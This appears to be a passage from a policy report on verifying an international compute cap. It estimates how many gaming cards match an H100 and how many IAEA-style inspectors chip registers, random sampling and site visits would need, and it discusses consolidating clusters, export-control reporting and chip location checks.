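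The full study has since appeared as a workshop paper, Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, Rahman found that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute with hardware too small to trigger monitoring. A run above 10^26 FLOP, the highest limit in current regulation, would need less than $4 billion of hardware. He considers such costs unappealing but not prohibitive.

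At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy about 128,000 (own calculation). That is a large purchase to hide, but it is only about a fifth of what Epoch thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The $4 billion estimate is also a long extrapolation, since 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.

MIRI still considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Governments would start by locating a very large share of existing chips, which would leave few to hide. The network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report it. Inspectors who visited one suspicious site could also find evidence that led to the others. Rahman's paper likewise treats chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered hardware as necessary.

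### How many gaming cards make a cluster?

The Pluralis run gives a rough idea of how a high-end card compares with an H100. It processed 170,000 tokens a second, at 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of peak capacity, so its machines had a combined peak speed of about 40,000 TFLOP/s. With one card in each of the 105 machines, the average was about 385 TFLOP/s per card, or 0.39 of an H100 (own calculation, assuming that peak capacity was measured with 16-bit numbers). Some of the cards were professional models, which are faster than some of the gaming cards.

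At that speed, about 41 cards equal 16 H100s. The memory rule makes little difference to gaming cards. A cluster of cards with 24 gigabytes each, the minimum for the Pluralis run, would pass the speed limit before it passed 1,280 gigabytes at the 54th card.

Because the draft by Scher and colleagues defines covered clusters by capacity, 50 such cards in one room would probably count as one. Animation studios, university laboratories and internet cafés could all have that many. A household with one or two cards would be far below the threshold.

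Registering every card would be a much larger task. The table shows the scale using three assumed populations of high-end cards, which are not estimates of how many exist. The last two columns compare them with about 30 million AI chips and 35 million H100-equivalents in September 2026.

| High-end cards in use (assumed) | H100-equivalents | Full sets of 41 | Added to the number of chips | Added to computing power |
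|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.4 million | 24,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 million | 3.9 million | 244,000 | 33% | 11% |
| 50 million | 19 million | 1.2 million | 167% | 56% |

If owners kept each card for five years, a stock of 10 million would mean about two million cards sold and two million retired each year. People also sell their old cards to one another, and a register would have to track those sales too.

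Counting gaming cards would increase the number of owners even more than the number of chips. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, while most gaming cards probably belong to people who own just one. Adding 10 million gaming cards would make the register a third longer and give inspectors perhaps millions more owners to deal with, but would cover only about 11% more computing power.

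### Would people pool that many cards?

For years, until Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, people around the world mined the cryptocurrency with graphics cards, and many joined online pools that shared out the rewards. Ethereum mining showed that strangers will run their cards day and night for a common project if it pays.

Cryptocurrency mining was easier than AI training because each card could work on its own guesses and exchange almost no data. Mining therefore shows that consumer cards can be recruited, but it doesn't show how well they would train a model together. Much mining also moved into warehouses with cheap electricity, which are easier to find than cards in homes.

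Epoch AI thinks today's decentralized training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the size of two other networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for roughly a gigawatt site, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train models, so the comparison is only of money.

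People are already paid to contribute computing power to AI training. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for doing this, and an automatic scoring system decided whose contributions counted. The Pluralis-8B run had room for 60 outside machines at a time, and 612 different internet addresses asked to join. These applicants are still a tiny fraction of the people who own suitable cards.

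### Where to draw the line

Most proposals leave gaming cards out, and US export rules have generally been lighter on chips not designed or marketed for data centers. But the fastest gaming cards have already been hard to separate from data center chips. Nvidia had to make a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China because the original exceeded the rules' performance limit.

A cutoff based on speed alone would not separate consumer cards from data-center chips well either. A consumer card with 0.39 times the speed of an H100 has a TPP of about 6,200 (own calculation). The cutoff of 4,000 in Dean's forecast would include that card but exclude Nvidia's H20, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,368. Memory separates the two groups better, since an H100 has 80 gigabytes and many gaming cards have 24. But developers can split a model across cards so that no card has to hold all of it, as Pluralis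 did.

The practical argument for excluding consumer cards is that a large pool of them is hard to keep secret. Pluralis had to publish its software, advertise for participants and admit strangers. A group that recruited this way for a forbidden run would quickly attract informants. To avoid strangers, it would have to buy thousands of cards itself, which would leave sales records and electricity bills and require staff who knew about them. Monitoring millions of homes to catch the rare case would be expensive and intrusive, and a treaty that required it could easily lose the public support it needs.

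This argument is strongest for very large runs. MIRI's estimate of tens of thousands of sites is for frontier-scale training, but its proposed ban starts at a much smaller scale. At the pace of the Pluralis run, about 370 similar machines would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year (own calculation). A few people could own and run that many without recruiting anyone. Consolidating chips at the start of a treaty wouldn't help, because it would collect AI chips but not gaming cards.

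Better training methods would also make the exclusion harder to defend over time. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then after about 3.4 years one gaming card could train a model that takes 16 H100s today. With a sixfold yearly fall, this would happen after about two years, and with a 20-fold fall, after about 15 months (own calculation). Even MIRI's fallback threshold of 8 H100-equivalents, or about 21 cards, would exempt nearly every household. A much lower threshold would mean registering gaming computers.

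## How large would a standing monitoring body have to be?

A body that visited every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents once a year would need roughly 240 to 640 staff, fewer than the world's nuclear inspectorate employs. At MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, yearly visits would take 14,000 to 38,000 staff (own calculations, with the inputs below). Inspectors would also have to check chips. The number of chips to check depends on how small a violation the treaty has to catch, while the number of visits depends on how many sites there are.

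### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. States declare what they hold and where, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, under agreements with 190 states. Its safeguards department employs around 870 people, about 275 of whom regularly travel as inspectors, according to an IAEA bulletin. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023.

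These figures give four ratios (own calculation, assuming that the agency counts each inspector's days separately):

- about 11 inspector-days per site each year;
- about 51 days in the field per inspector each year;
- about 3.2 staff for every inspector;
- about 0.67 staff per site.

The days include travel, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (2026). So they overstate the time inspectors spend inside each facility, but a staffing estimate has to include travel time anyway.

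Sites vary widely around this average. In 2025, Japan's own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's, spent 1,954 person-days at 127 facilities, or about 15 per facility (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). Three reprocessing facilities, which handle plutonium in bulk, took 717 of those person-days, about 240 each. The 55 facilities at commercial power reactors took 183, a little over three each. Power reactors are the better model for a hall full of servers because they hold their fuel in large, countable assemblies.

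The IAEA's workload seems to follow the number of sites more than the amount of nuclear material. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 3,011 field checks at 1,314 sites that year, when the amount of material under safeguards was 24% higher than in 2010. In 2024, the amount was still growing, but the agency reported about as many sites and checks as in 2018.

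The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the ban on those weapons, inspects only some of the plants that states declare. It planned 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2025, down from 241 annually before the pandemic. At 200 visits a year, inspectors would take 45 years to see 9,000 AI sites once.

### Checking chips by random sample

Inspectors with a complete register can check a random sample instead of every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes inspectors choosing serial numbers at random and asking the owner to produce those chips. As with sales records, if 1% of the register is false, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 0.05% of the chips were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 6,000 for the same chance of finding one (own calculation).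 The size of the register hardly matters, so a sample of 300 would work about as well for 30 million chips as for a million.

Inspectors enforcing a cap have to detect a certain number of missing chips, whatever share of the register they make up. In a register of 30 million, 0.05% is 15,000 chips, while 32 H100s can reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. To detect the same number of missing chips in a larger register, inspectors have to increase their sample in proportion to the register's size.

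#### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the only detailed published staffing estimate. His scheme checks both whether the chips are still there and what they have been used for.

Each chip would run firmware that occasionally interrupts the chip's work to save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would draw chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer would then have to show which training run produced each fingerprint, so inspectors would need to sample only one chip from a forbidden run to expose it.

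The number of chips to check in each period is

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T), where q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

The symbols mean:

- p is the chance of catching a forbidden run;
- H is the training limit in FLOP;
- a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips in the register;
- f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day;
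- M is the number of days inspectors allow themselves to discover a run after it ends.

The run needs H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives their share of the register. The last factor is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over a 30-day period.

In Shavit's example, a monitoring body would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The example has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts 30 days. The run would need about 1,270 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month (own calculation from his inputs), or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year.

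He described this as the situation after several more years of growth. His example assumes 30 million H100-equivalents of total computing power, close to the estimate of 35 million for September 2026, so that growth has already happened. The table applies his formula to that stock and to the 75 million H100-equivalents that would exist after five years of flat sales. All of its figures are this report's calculations using his other inputs.

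| Training limit | Chips checked per year | Inspectors now | Inspectors after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,700 | 3 | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 27,000 | 27 | 57 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 270,000 | 270 | 570 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 million | 2,700 | 5,700 |

Enforcing the limit of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* would take a handful of people to check chips, while enforcing MIRI's limit would take ten times as many inspectors as the IAEA has, not counting support staff.

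Lowering the limit over time would add far more work for inspectors than growth in the number of chips. If a limit of 10^25 FLOP fell threefold a year to keep up with better training methods, inspectors would have to check about 11 million chips a month after five years, nearly a quarter of all chips. At Shavit's rate, that would take about 139,000 inspectors (own calculation). Shavit acknowledges that faster chips and better methods would increase the sample needed to police a fixed level of AI capability, but expects training runs near the frontier to stay detectable with few samples.

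#### What the scheme assumes

The formula depends on several conditions that don't hold today. Chips would need the logging firmware, but Shavit noted that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features to support it. Some may be impossible to upgrade or even to locate. The check on the developer's records also relies on a method that his paper presents as an open problem.

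Every chip also has to be in the register, because sampling can show that a registered chip is missing but cannot find one that was never declared. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory for this reason.

Inspectors also need access to all countries and companies at once, because several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and an audit of any one of them would probably find nothing. Shavit addresses this by treating the world's whole stock of chips as if it had one owner, and the table does the same.

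His guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because fingerprints from the first half of such a run look the same as those from a legal run. Inspectors could halve the limit they test for, but that would double the sample size.

The formula assumes all chips are equally fast, but a cheater would choose the fastest. B200s are about twice as fast as the average chip in the September 2026 stock, so a run on B200s would use about half as many chips, and inspectors would have to check about twice as many. They could avoid this by sampling fast chips more often (own calculation).

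Shavit shows that a cheater gains little by slowing down a training run. A longer run needs fewer chips, but inspectors have more months to find one of them. He estimates that slowing down improves the cheater's chances of avoiding detection by less than 5%.

#### The cost to owners

Baker used a simpler version of the same formula to compare AI inspections with the IAEA's work. He assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist now. Inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching such a violation. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items and checks 25,000 seals a year, and concluded that AI inspections would take less than ten times as much work as the IAEA's.

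He calls these calculations extremely rough, and they cover only large violations. 32 H100s running for a year could break MIRI's ban on training, which makes the ban more than 300 times stricter than his smallest case.

Baker also assumes that checking one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, presumably because they work together. Owners would then lose about 0.24% of the world's chip time at 270,000 checks a year, and 2.4% at the 2.7 million needed for MIRI's limit (own calculations). With yearly spending on AI chips and data centers near $1 trillion, that loss would probably cost owners much more than the inspectors' salaries.

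Shavit suggests bringing servers to a neutral inspection site after removing sensitive parts such as storage. That would help owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their buildings, and would reduce inspectors' travel, but it would take the servers out of use for longer.

### Why visits grow with the number of sites

A random sample of chips mostly leads to large sites, because most chips are there. Suppose inspectors sampled 6,000 chips worldwide. If the earlier even-spread illustration also holds for China, sites of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents have about 5% of the world's computing power, so only about 280 of the 6,000 checks would take place there. Inspectors would see at most a few hundred of the roughly 47,000 sites of that size (own calculation).

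Sampling may be acceptable if the aim is to catch widespread cheating. It isn't enough if the treaty requires inspectors to confirm each declaration, because it saves no work at a small site. To be 95% sure of noticing one missing chip at a site with 16, an inspector has to check all 16.

Besides finding listed chips, Baker's inspectors would count the chips in server rooms, look for chips in rooms that supposedly have none, and compare the building with its declared plan. Someone would also have to watch the exits so that nobody moved chips out of an area before inspectors reached it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that people with the expertise to inspect data centers already exist, but that nobody has settled which standards they should enforce.

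#### The staffing model

The model below multiplies the number of sites by the staff each one needs. Its inputs are:

- Sites. The counts start from the even-spread illustration for smaller owners, scaled up to a world stock of 35 million H100-equivalents, plus a third for Chinese owners. They also include 80 sites of the largest companies, which doubles the 39 known sites because Epoch's list covers less than half of the world's computing power.
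- Inspector-days. The low figure is 4 per site each year, slightly more than Japan's inspectors spend on a power reactor facility. The high figure is 11, the IAEA's average.
- Field days and support staff. Each inspector spends 51 days a year in the field and there are 3.2 staff for every inspector, as at the IAEA. This gives 0.25 to 0.67 staff per site for yearly visits.
- Constant presence. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five people. With the IAEA's ratio of support staff, it takes about 16.
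- Growth. After five years of flat chip sales, the stock would be 2.1 times as large, and the model assumes that the number of sites grows by the same factor.

| Sites above | Sites now | Staff for yearly visits | Staff for constant presence | Sites after five years | Staff for yearly visits | Staff for constant presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 160 | 40–110 | 800–2,600 | 340 | 85–230 | 1,700–5,400 |
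| 1,000 | 960 | 240–640 | 4,800–15,000 | 2,100 | 530–1,400 | 11,000–34,000 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 2,300–6,000 | 45,000–140,000 | 19,000 | 4,800–13,000 | 95,000–300,000 |
| 16 | 56,000 | 14,000–38,000 | 280,000–900,000 | 120,000 | 30,000–80,000 | 600,000–1.9 million |

The budget in the next table assumes $250,000 a year per staff member for pay, travel, equipment and offices. This is a round number, not a figure from any agency's accounts.

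| Sites above | Yearly visits, now | Constant presence, now | Yearly visits, after five years | Constant presence, after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | $10–27 million | $0.2–0.6 billion | $21–57 million | $0.4–1.4 billion |
| 1,000 | $60–160 million | $1.2–3.8 billion | $130–350 million | $2.6–8.4 billion |
| 100 | $0.6–1.5 billion | $11–36 billion | $1.2–3.2 billion | $24–76 billion |
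| 16 | $3.5–9.4 billion | $70–220 billion | $7.5–20 billion | $150–480 billion |

The number of sites is by far the least certain input to the staffing estimate. If every site were exactly at the threshold size, the earlier ceilings, scaled to September 2026, would allow about 1,800, 7,800, 78,000 and 485,000 sites. Visiting each site yearly at the IAEA's ratio would take 1,200, 5,200, 52,000 and 325,000 staff, respectively. The lowest defensible estimate is 10 to 26 staff, which would cover only the 39 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents that researchers have already found.

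The length of each visit matters more for the largest sites. According to an IAEA description that Baker quotes, a full inventory at a big nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. If all 160 sites in the top row needed 140 inspector-days each, the staff for yearly visits would rise from about 110 to 1,400 (own calculation). Random sampling should keep visits well below 140 inspector-days. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, an inspector checks about 20 per field day, so a sample of 300 would take 15 inspector-days.

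The model leaves out checks on sites just below the threshold, which could roughly double the number of visits.

The model also omits a falling size threshold. Suppose a treaty began with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents and cut it to a third each year. After five years of flat sales, the threshold would be 41 H100-equivalents and the treaty would cover about 47,000 sites. Yearly visits would take 12,000 to 31,000 staff, up from about 100 at the start (own calculation). An inspectorate would struggle to grow that fast, since new inspectors need training and each state has to accept them.

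#### When inspecting costs more than the chips

Visiting a site once a year would cost about $63,000 to $168,000 in this model. A set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so three to eight years of visits would cost as much as the chips. Having five people watch the same chips in shifts would cost $1.25 million a year. A government would save money by buying the chips at sites this small instead of monitoring them.

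At 1,000 H100-equivalents and above, even the high estimate for the cost of yearly inspection visits, $160 million, is less than 0.02% of yearly spending on AI chips and data centers. Finding a few hundred qualified people whom both the United States and China would accept may be harder than paying them.

#### Cameras instead of people

Yearly visits are too rare to stop a forbidden run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so inspectors would have to come about 30 times a year to arrive before a run finished. At the model's low end, that would take 7.5 staff per site, more than the five needed to keep someone there permanently (own calculation).

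Inspectors could do much of this monitoring with cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data center through a few controlled gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile factories under the START treaty. Data centers already have fences and cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to check that nobody removed, added or modified any.

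Nuclear inspectors already rely on equipment like this. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where normal inspections of three damaged reactors are difficult, cameras and radiation monitors run continuously, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, Japan and the IAEA jointly run an on-site laboratory and use unattended measuring equipment, according to a statement by the Japanese diplomat Chitaru Shimizu (2026) to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

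If one person could watch the cameras of 20 sites, round-the-clock coverage would take five people per 20 sites, or 0.25 per site. That would double the staff at the low end of the yearly-visit estimate but require far fewer people than constant presence (own calculation). Cameras show only that the chips are still in place, so inspectors would also need logs like Shavit's to know what the chips are computing.

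### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

The IAEA's ratios come from a stable group of sites. Building a nuclear plant takes years and requires a license, and the agency has had about 1,300 sites on its list since at least 2018. An AI site can be a rented room, and owners can truck the chips to another site. Keeping the register up to date would therefore take more staff per site than the IAEA has. In the flat-sales scenario, the register would change 17 million times in the first year.

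But chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Each has a serial number, whereas a fuel plant may hold uranium as powder, pellets and scrap that inspectors have to weigh and sample. Being able to count items makes a large difference to inspection time. In Japan, inspectors spent about 70 times as long at each reprocessing facility as at each power reactor facility (own calculation).

The IAEA also spends most of its effort on declared sites. In 2018, only 183 of its 3,011 field checks were short-notice visits under the rules that help inspectors look for undeclared activity. Baker found that the strongest nuclear systems have no known major failures, but that an earlier IAEA system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Today the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services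 to find secret sites.

A compute cap would need more of this search work, because a hidden set of chips can be small. The staffing model includes none of it, and there are no published figures for how many analysts, investigators and informants a search would take.

More staff would not help where a state refuses access. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field checks in Iran in February 2026. In its statement for 2025, it could draw no conclusion about nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, at facilities that military attacks hit in June 2025. Iran had earlier withdrawn its approval of experienced inspectors, which the Japan Atomic Energy Agency lists among the IAEA's difficulties there.

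### Who would employ the inspectors

Most of these people would not have to work for an international body. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose a central division to coordinate verification, while member states monitor and inspect sites with their own staff, including their intelligence services. The international office could be small, but the total number of inspectors would be about the same, or higher if rival states each insisted on checking the same sites.

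Japan divides its nuclear inspection work between the regulator and a designated nonprofit center. In 2025 the regulator's own staff did only 144 of the 1,954 person-days of inspection, and the center did the rest. Japan also requires much more of large holders than of small ones. Its 2,177 licensed users of controlled nuclear material filed 4,958 reports that year, but inspectors made regular safeguards inspections at only 127 facilities. If an AI register worked this way, most owners of small clusters would file reports and rarely see an inspector.

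Relying on reports without visits would reduce the staff needed for the lower thresholds but weaken the checks at the sites that are hardest to monitor by other means. MIRI chose its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents because it worried about small clusters, so skipping visits would undercut the threshold's purpose.

### What governments already collect

Export controls have begun to produce some of the records a compute cap would need. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Earlier controls mostly covered chip shipments, while this one also covers renting chips out remotely (National Law Review, 2026).

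Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100-equivalents. A customer just below the limit could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days (own calculation).

The limit applies to the computing power a data center provides to these companies, not to the size of the building. Sites that operate as one pool count together, so an owner can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company. MIRI's draft has a similar condition for chips that "perform workloads together", and US officials will now have to work out how to apply a condition of this kind.

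The rule leaves most of the checking to sellers. An exporter has to obtain records showing how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center won't provide enough information, US officials presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data center that starts renting to restricted companies after the sale needs permission, and those already renting to them have 90 days to get a license.

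A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of smuggling. Sales there need a license unless the buyer is an American company. Exporters must report these exempt sales by the first business day of the next month, listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination and end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

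These reports would help inspectors compare sales with declarations, but the required fields, as the National Law Review lists them, don't include serial numbers. An inspector could confirm that a company bought 5,000 chips but not that the 5,000 in its building are the same ones. The reports also cover only some sales to five countries, and the rule doesn't require them for chips that stay in the United States, where 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up.

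Reporting under the chemical weapons treaty is broader but slower. British companies, universities and public bodies send their figures to the government, which passes them on to the international inspectorate. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days after the end of the year, and forecasts 60 to 90 days before the next one begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. On that timetable, a chip bought in January might not appear in a declaration of past activity until March of the following year. By then, even a cluster of 100 H100s could have completed three runs of 10^24 FLOP (own calculation).

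Monthly reports would suit chips better. If every owner of a site above 100 H100-equivalents filed one, a monitoring body would receive about 108,000 a year, 22 times as many as Japan's nuclear regulator handles (own calculation). Software could check most of them against sales records and flag mismatches, so inspectors would know where to go first.

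## Which choices would make the task smaller?

At MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, about 98% of the 56,000 sites in the staffing model have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Together these small sites hold about a tenth of the world's computing power (own calculation, from the even-spread illustration). Negotiators could avoid most of the inspectors' work by agreeing to remove chips from the small sites, keep new chips out of them, check them remotely or exempt them.

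### Moving small clusters into fewer buildings

Article V of the MIRI draft would reduce the number of sites to monitor by moving chips into declared facilities. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, register it and move it into one of these facilities. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve each move. If there were still too many sites to monitor, that body could tell governments to merge them further.

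Large data centers would stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. Scher and colleagues expect that some smaller clusters would have to move into larger data centers, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

The table shows the estimated effect, using the staffing model's inputs. The estimates assume that merged chips go into new sites of a fixed size and that larger sites stay where they are. All figures are this report's calculations for September 2026.

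| Arrangement | Sites | Staff for yearly visits | Staff for constant presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 56,000 | 14,000–38,000 | 280,000–900,000 |
| Everything below 1,000 H100-equivalents merged into sites of 10,000 | 1,300 | 330–890 | 6,600–21,000 |
| Everything below 10,000 merged into sites of 10,000 | 730 | 180–490 | 3,700–12,000 |
| Everything below 10,000 merged into sites of 100,000 | 220 | 55–150 | 1,100–3,500 |

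The last column matters most for MIRI's plan, because Article VII of the draft calls for continuous on-site verification of how owners use their chips. Inspectors could do part of this with cameras and sensors. According to the draft's notes, the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Two at each of 1,300 AI sites would be 2,600 people, compared with 112,000 if no sites were merged (own calculation, without support staff).

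#### Can it be done in 120 days?

Emptying 55,000 small sites in 120 days would mean clearing about 460 a day. Inspectors would have the right to watch each transfer, but having one inspector spend a day at each end of every move would take 110,000 inspector-days, nearly eight times what the IAEA's inspectors spent in the field in 2023 (own calculation). Domestic police and officials would have to do most of the work.

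Moving chips out of the small sites would also require space for them elsewhere. The small sites hold about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 3.7 gigawatts at 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That is three times the power of the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in late November 2026 (own calculation). Scher and colleagues concede that governments might have to build more data center capacity, and that moving the chips could take longer than finding them. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

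Spare room in existing data centers would cover some of the gap. Governments could also meet the deadline by storing chips switched off, since an unpowered chip needs only a guarded warehouse. Article VII already requires owners to turn off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. But owners couldn't use the stored chips until someone found data center space for them.

The slower schedule in the draft's appendix, which leaves the smallest clusters until last, would reduce the time pressure. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach might also give states more time to hide chips.

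#### What small owners would lose

A university with three eight-chip H100 servers would have to move them to another building and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. That is a fair point for most users, but less so for owners who keep their own servers because they handle medical records or confidential research, and for engineers who need physical access to the machines.

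Someone would also have to pay for the space and electricity. The draft's notes suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation. Buying every cluster of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would cost about $51 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Yearly visits to the same 47,000 sites would cost $3 billion to $8 billion a year, so the purchase would pay for itself in 6 to 17 years (own calculation). Used chips should cost less, which would shorten that period.

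Even a register updated every 90 days would have gaps, because about 130 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP between updates (own calculation). Advance notice of transfers would help only with owners who give it.

### Following new chips, or stopping production

Consolidation wouldn't last if new chips kept going to new small sites. Article VI would have inspectors follow each chip from the making of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and server assembly, to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders.

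Earlier researchers preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings because so few factories make the chips. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large, fast memory and specialized arithmetic units.

Tracking chips from the plants that make them would need few inspectors. If there were 100 plants in total, including those for memory, packaging, testing and assembly, keeping inspectors at all of them constantly would take 500 to 1,600 staff (own calculation; the 100 is an assumption). Tracking would save many more inspectors later. After five years of flat sales, the staffing model projects 120,000 sites above 16 H100-equivalents. If every new chip went to a facility already on the register, 64,000 of those sites would never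 exist, and yearly visits would take 16,000 to 42,000 fewer people (own calculation).

Tracking covers only factories whose governments cooperate. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a member of the 1998 Congress, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. MIRI's plan assumes that China would be a founding member. Without China, inspectors would miss a fast-growing supply chain.

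#### Limiting or ending production

The draft would also let its governing council limit yearly output to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Replacing the fifth of the stock that wears out each year would take about 6 million chips, a little over half of current sales. If output only replaced those chips, the register would stay near 30 million chips, but computing power would rise towards 52 million H100-equivalents because new chips are faster than the ones they replace (own calculation).

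Scher and colleagues consider a complete halt to chip production as a fallback in case tracking fails. A halt would leave no new chips to divert, although inspectors would still have to watch the factories. At the earlier retirement rate of 20% a year, the number of sites above 16 would fall to about 18,000 after five years, and yearly visits would take 4,500 to 12,000 staff instead of 30,000 to 80,000 (own calculation).

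A halt would also lengthen "breakout", the time a state that quit the treaty would need to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories. They still prefer to allow production, because existing AI services are useful and they expect monitoring to work. Their case for allowing it therefore depends on how well the tracking works.

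### Chips that report their own location

Inspectors would visit less often if they could verify chips' locations remotely. The usual method uses "landmark" servers at known locations, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A server sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers from the server (own calculation).

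Timing a chip's replies over a network is accurate enough to show that a chip meant for Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but a compute cap needs more than that. If an owner moved a chip from a declared hall to a hidden one 20 kilometers away, the reply would take only about 0.2 milliseconds longer over optical fiber (own calculation), which ordinary network delays could mask. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing.

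#### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want location checks for a narrower purpose, to stop smuggling to China. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), as introduced, accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. According to the bill, such checks could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on advanced chips before export or transfer abroad, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

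The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put a companion version in its annual defense bill, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defense package, people familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package. This version would require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for exported chips.

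The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the House committee approved would cost the government only $12 million through 2031. Chip makers and their customers would do most of the work, and they are the main critics. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Townhall, has called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Townhall piece compares the bill to the 1998 rules that treated American satellites as weapons, after which foreign firms marketed satellites with no American parts.

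Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, raises other problems. Owners could fake or block location signals, honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers worked around them, and a list of chip locations would attract attackers. He adds that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or a Chinese intermediary, and its location wouldn't show which. Inspectors with access to the building could address some of these problems, but the bill does not create an international inspectorate.

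#### What is already in use

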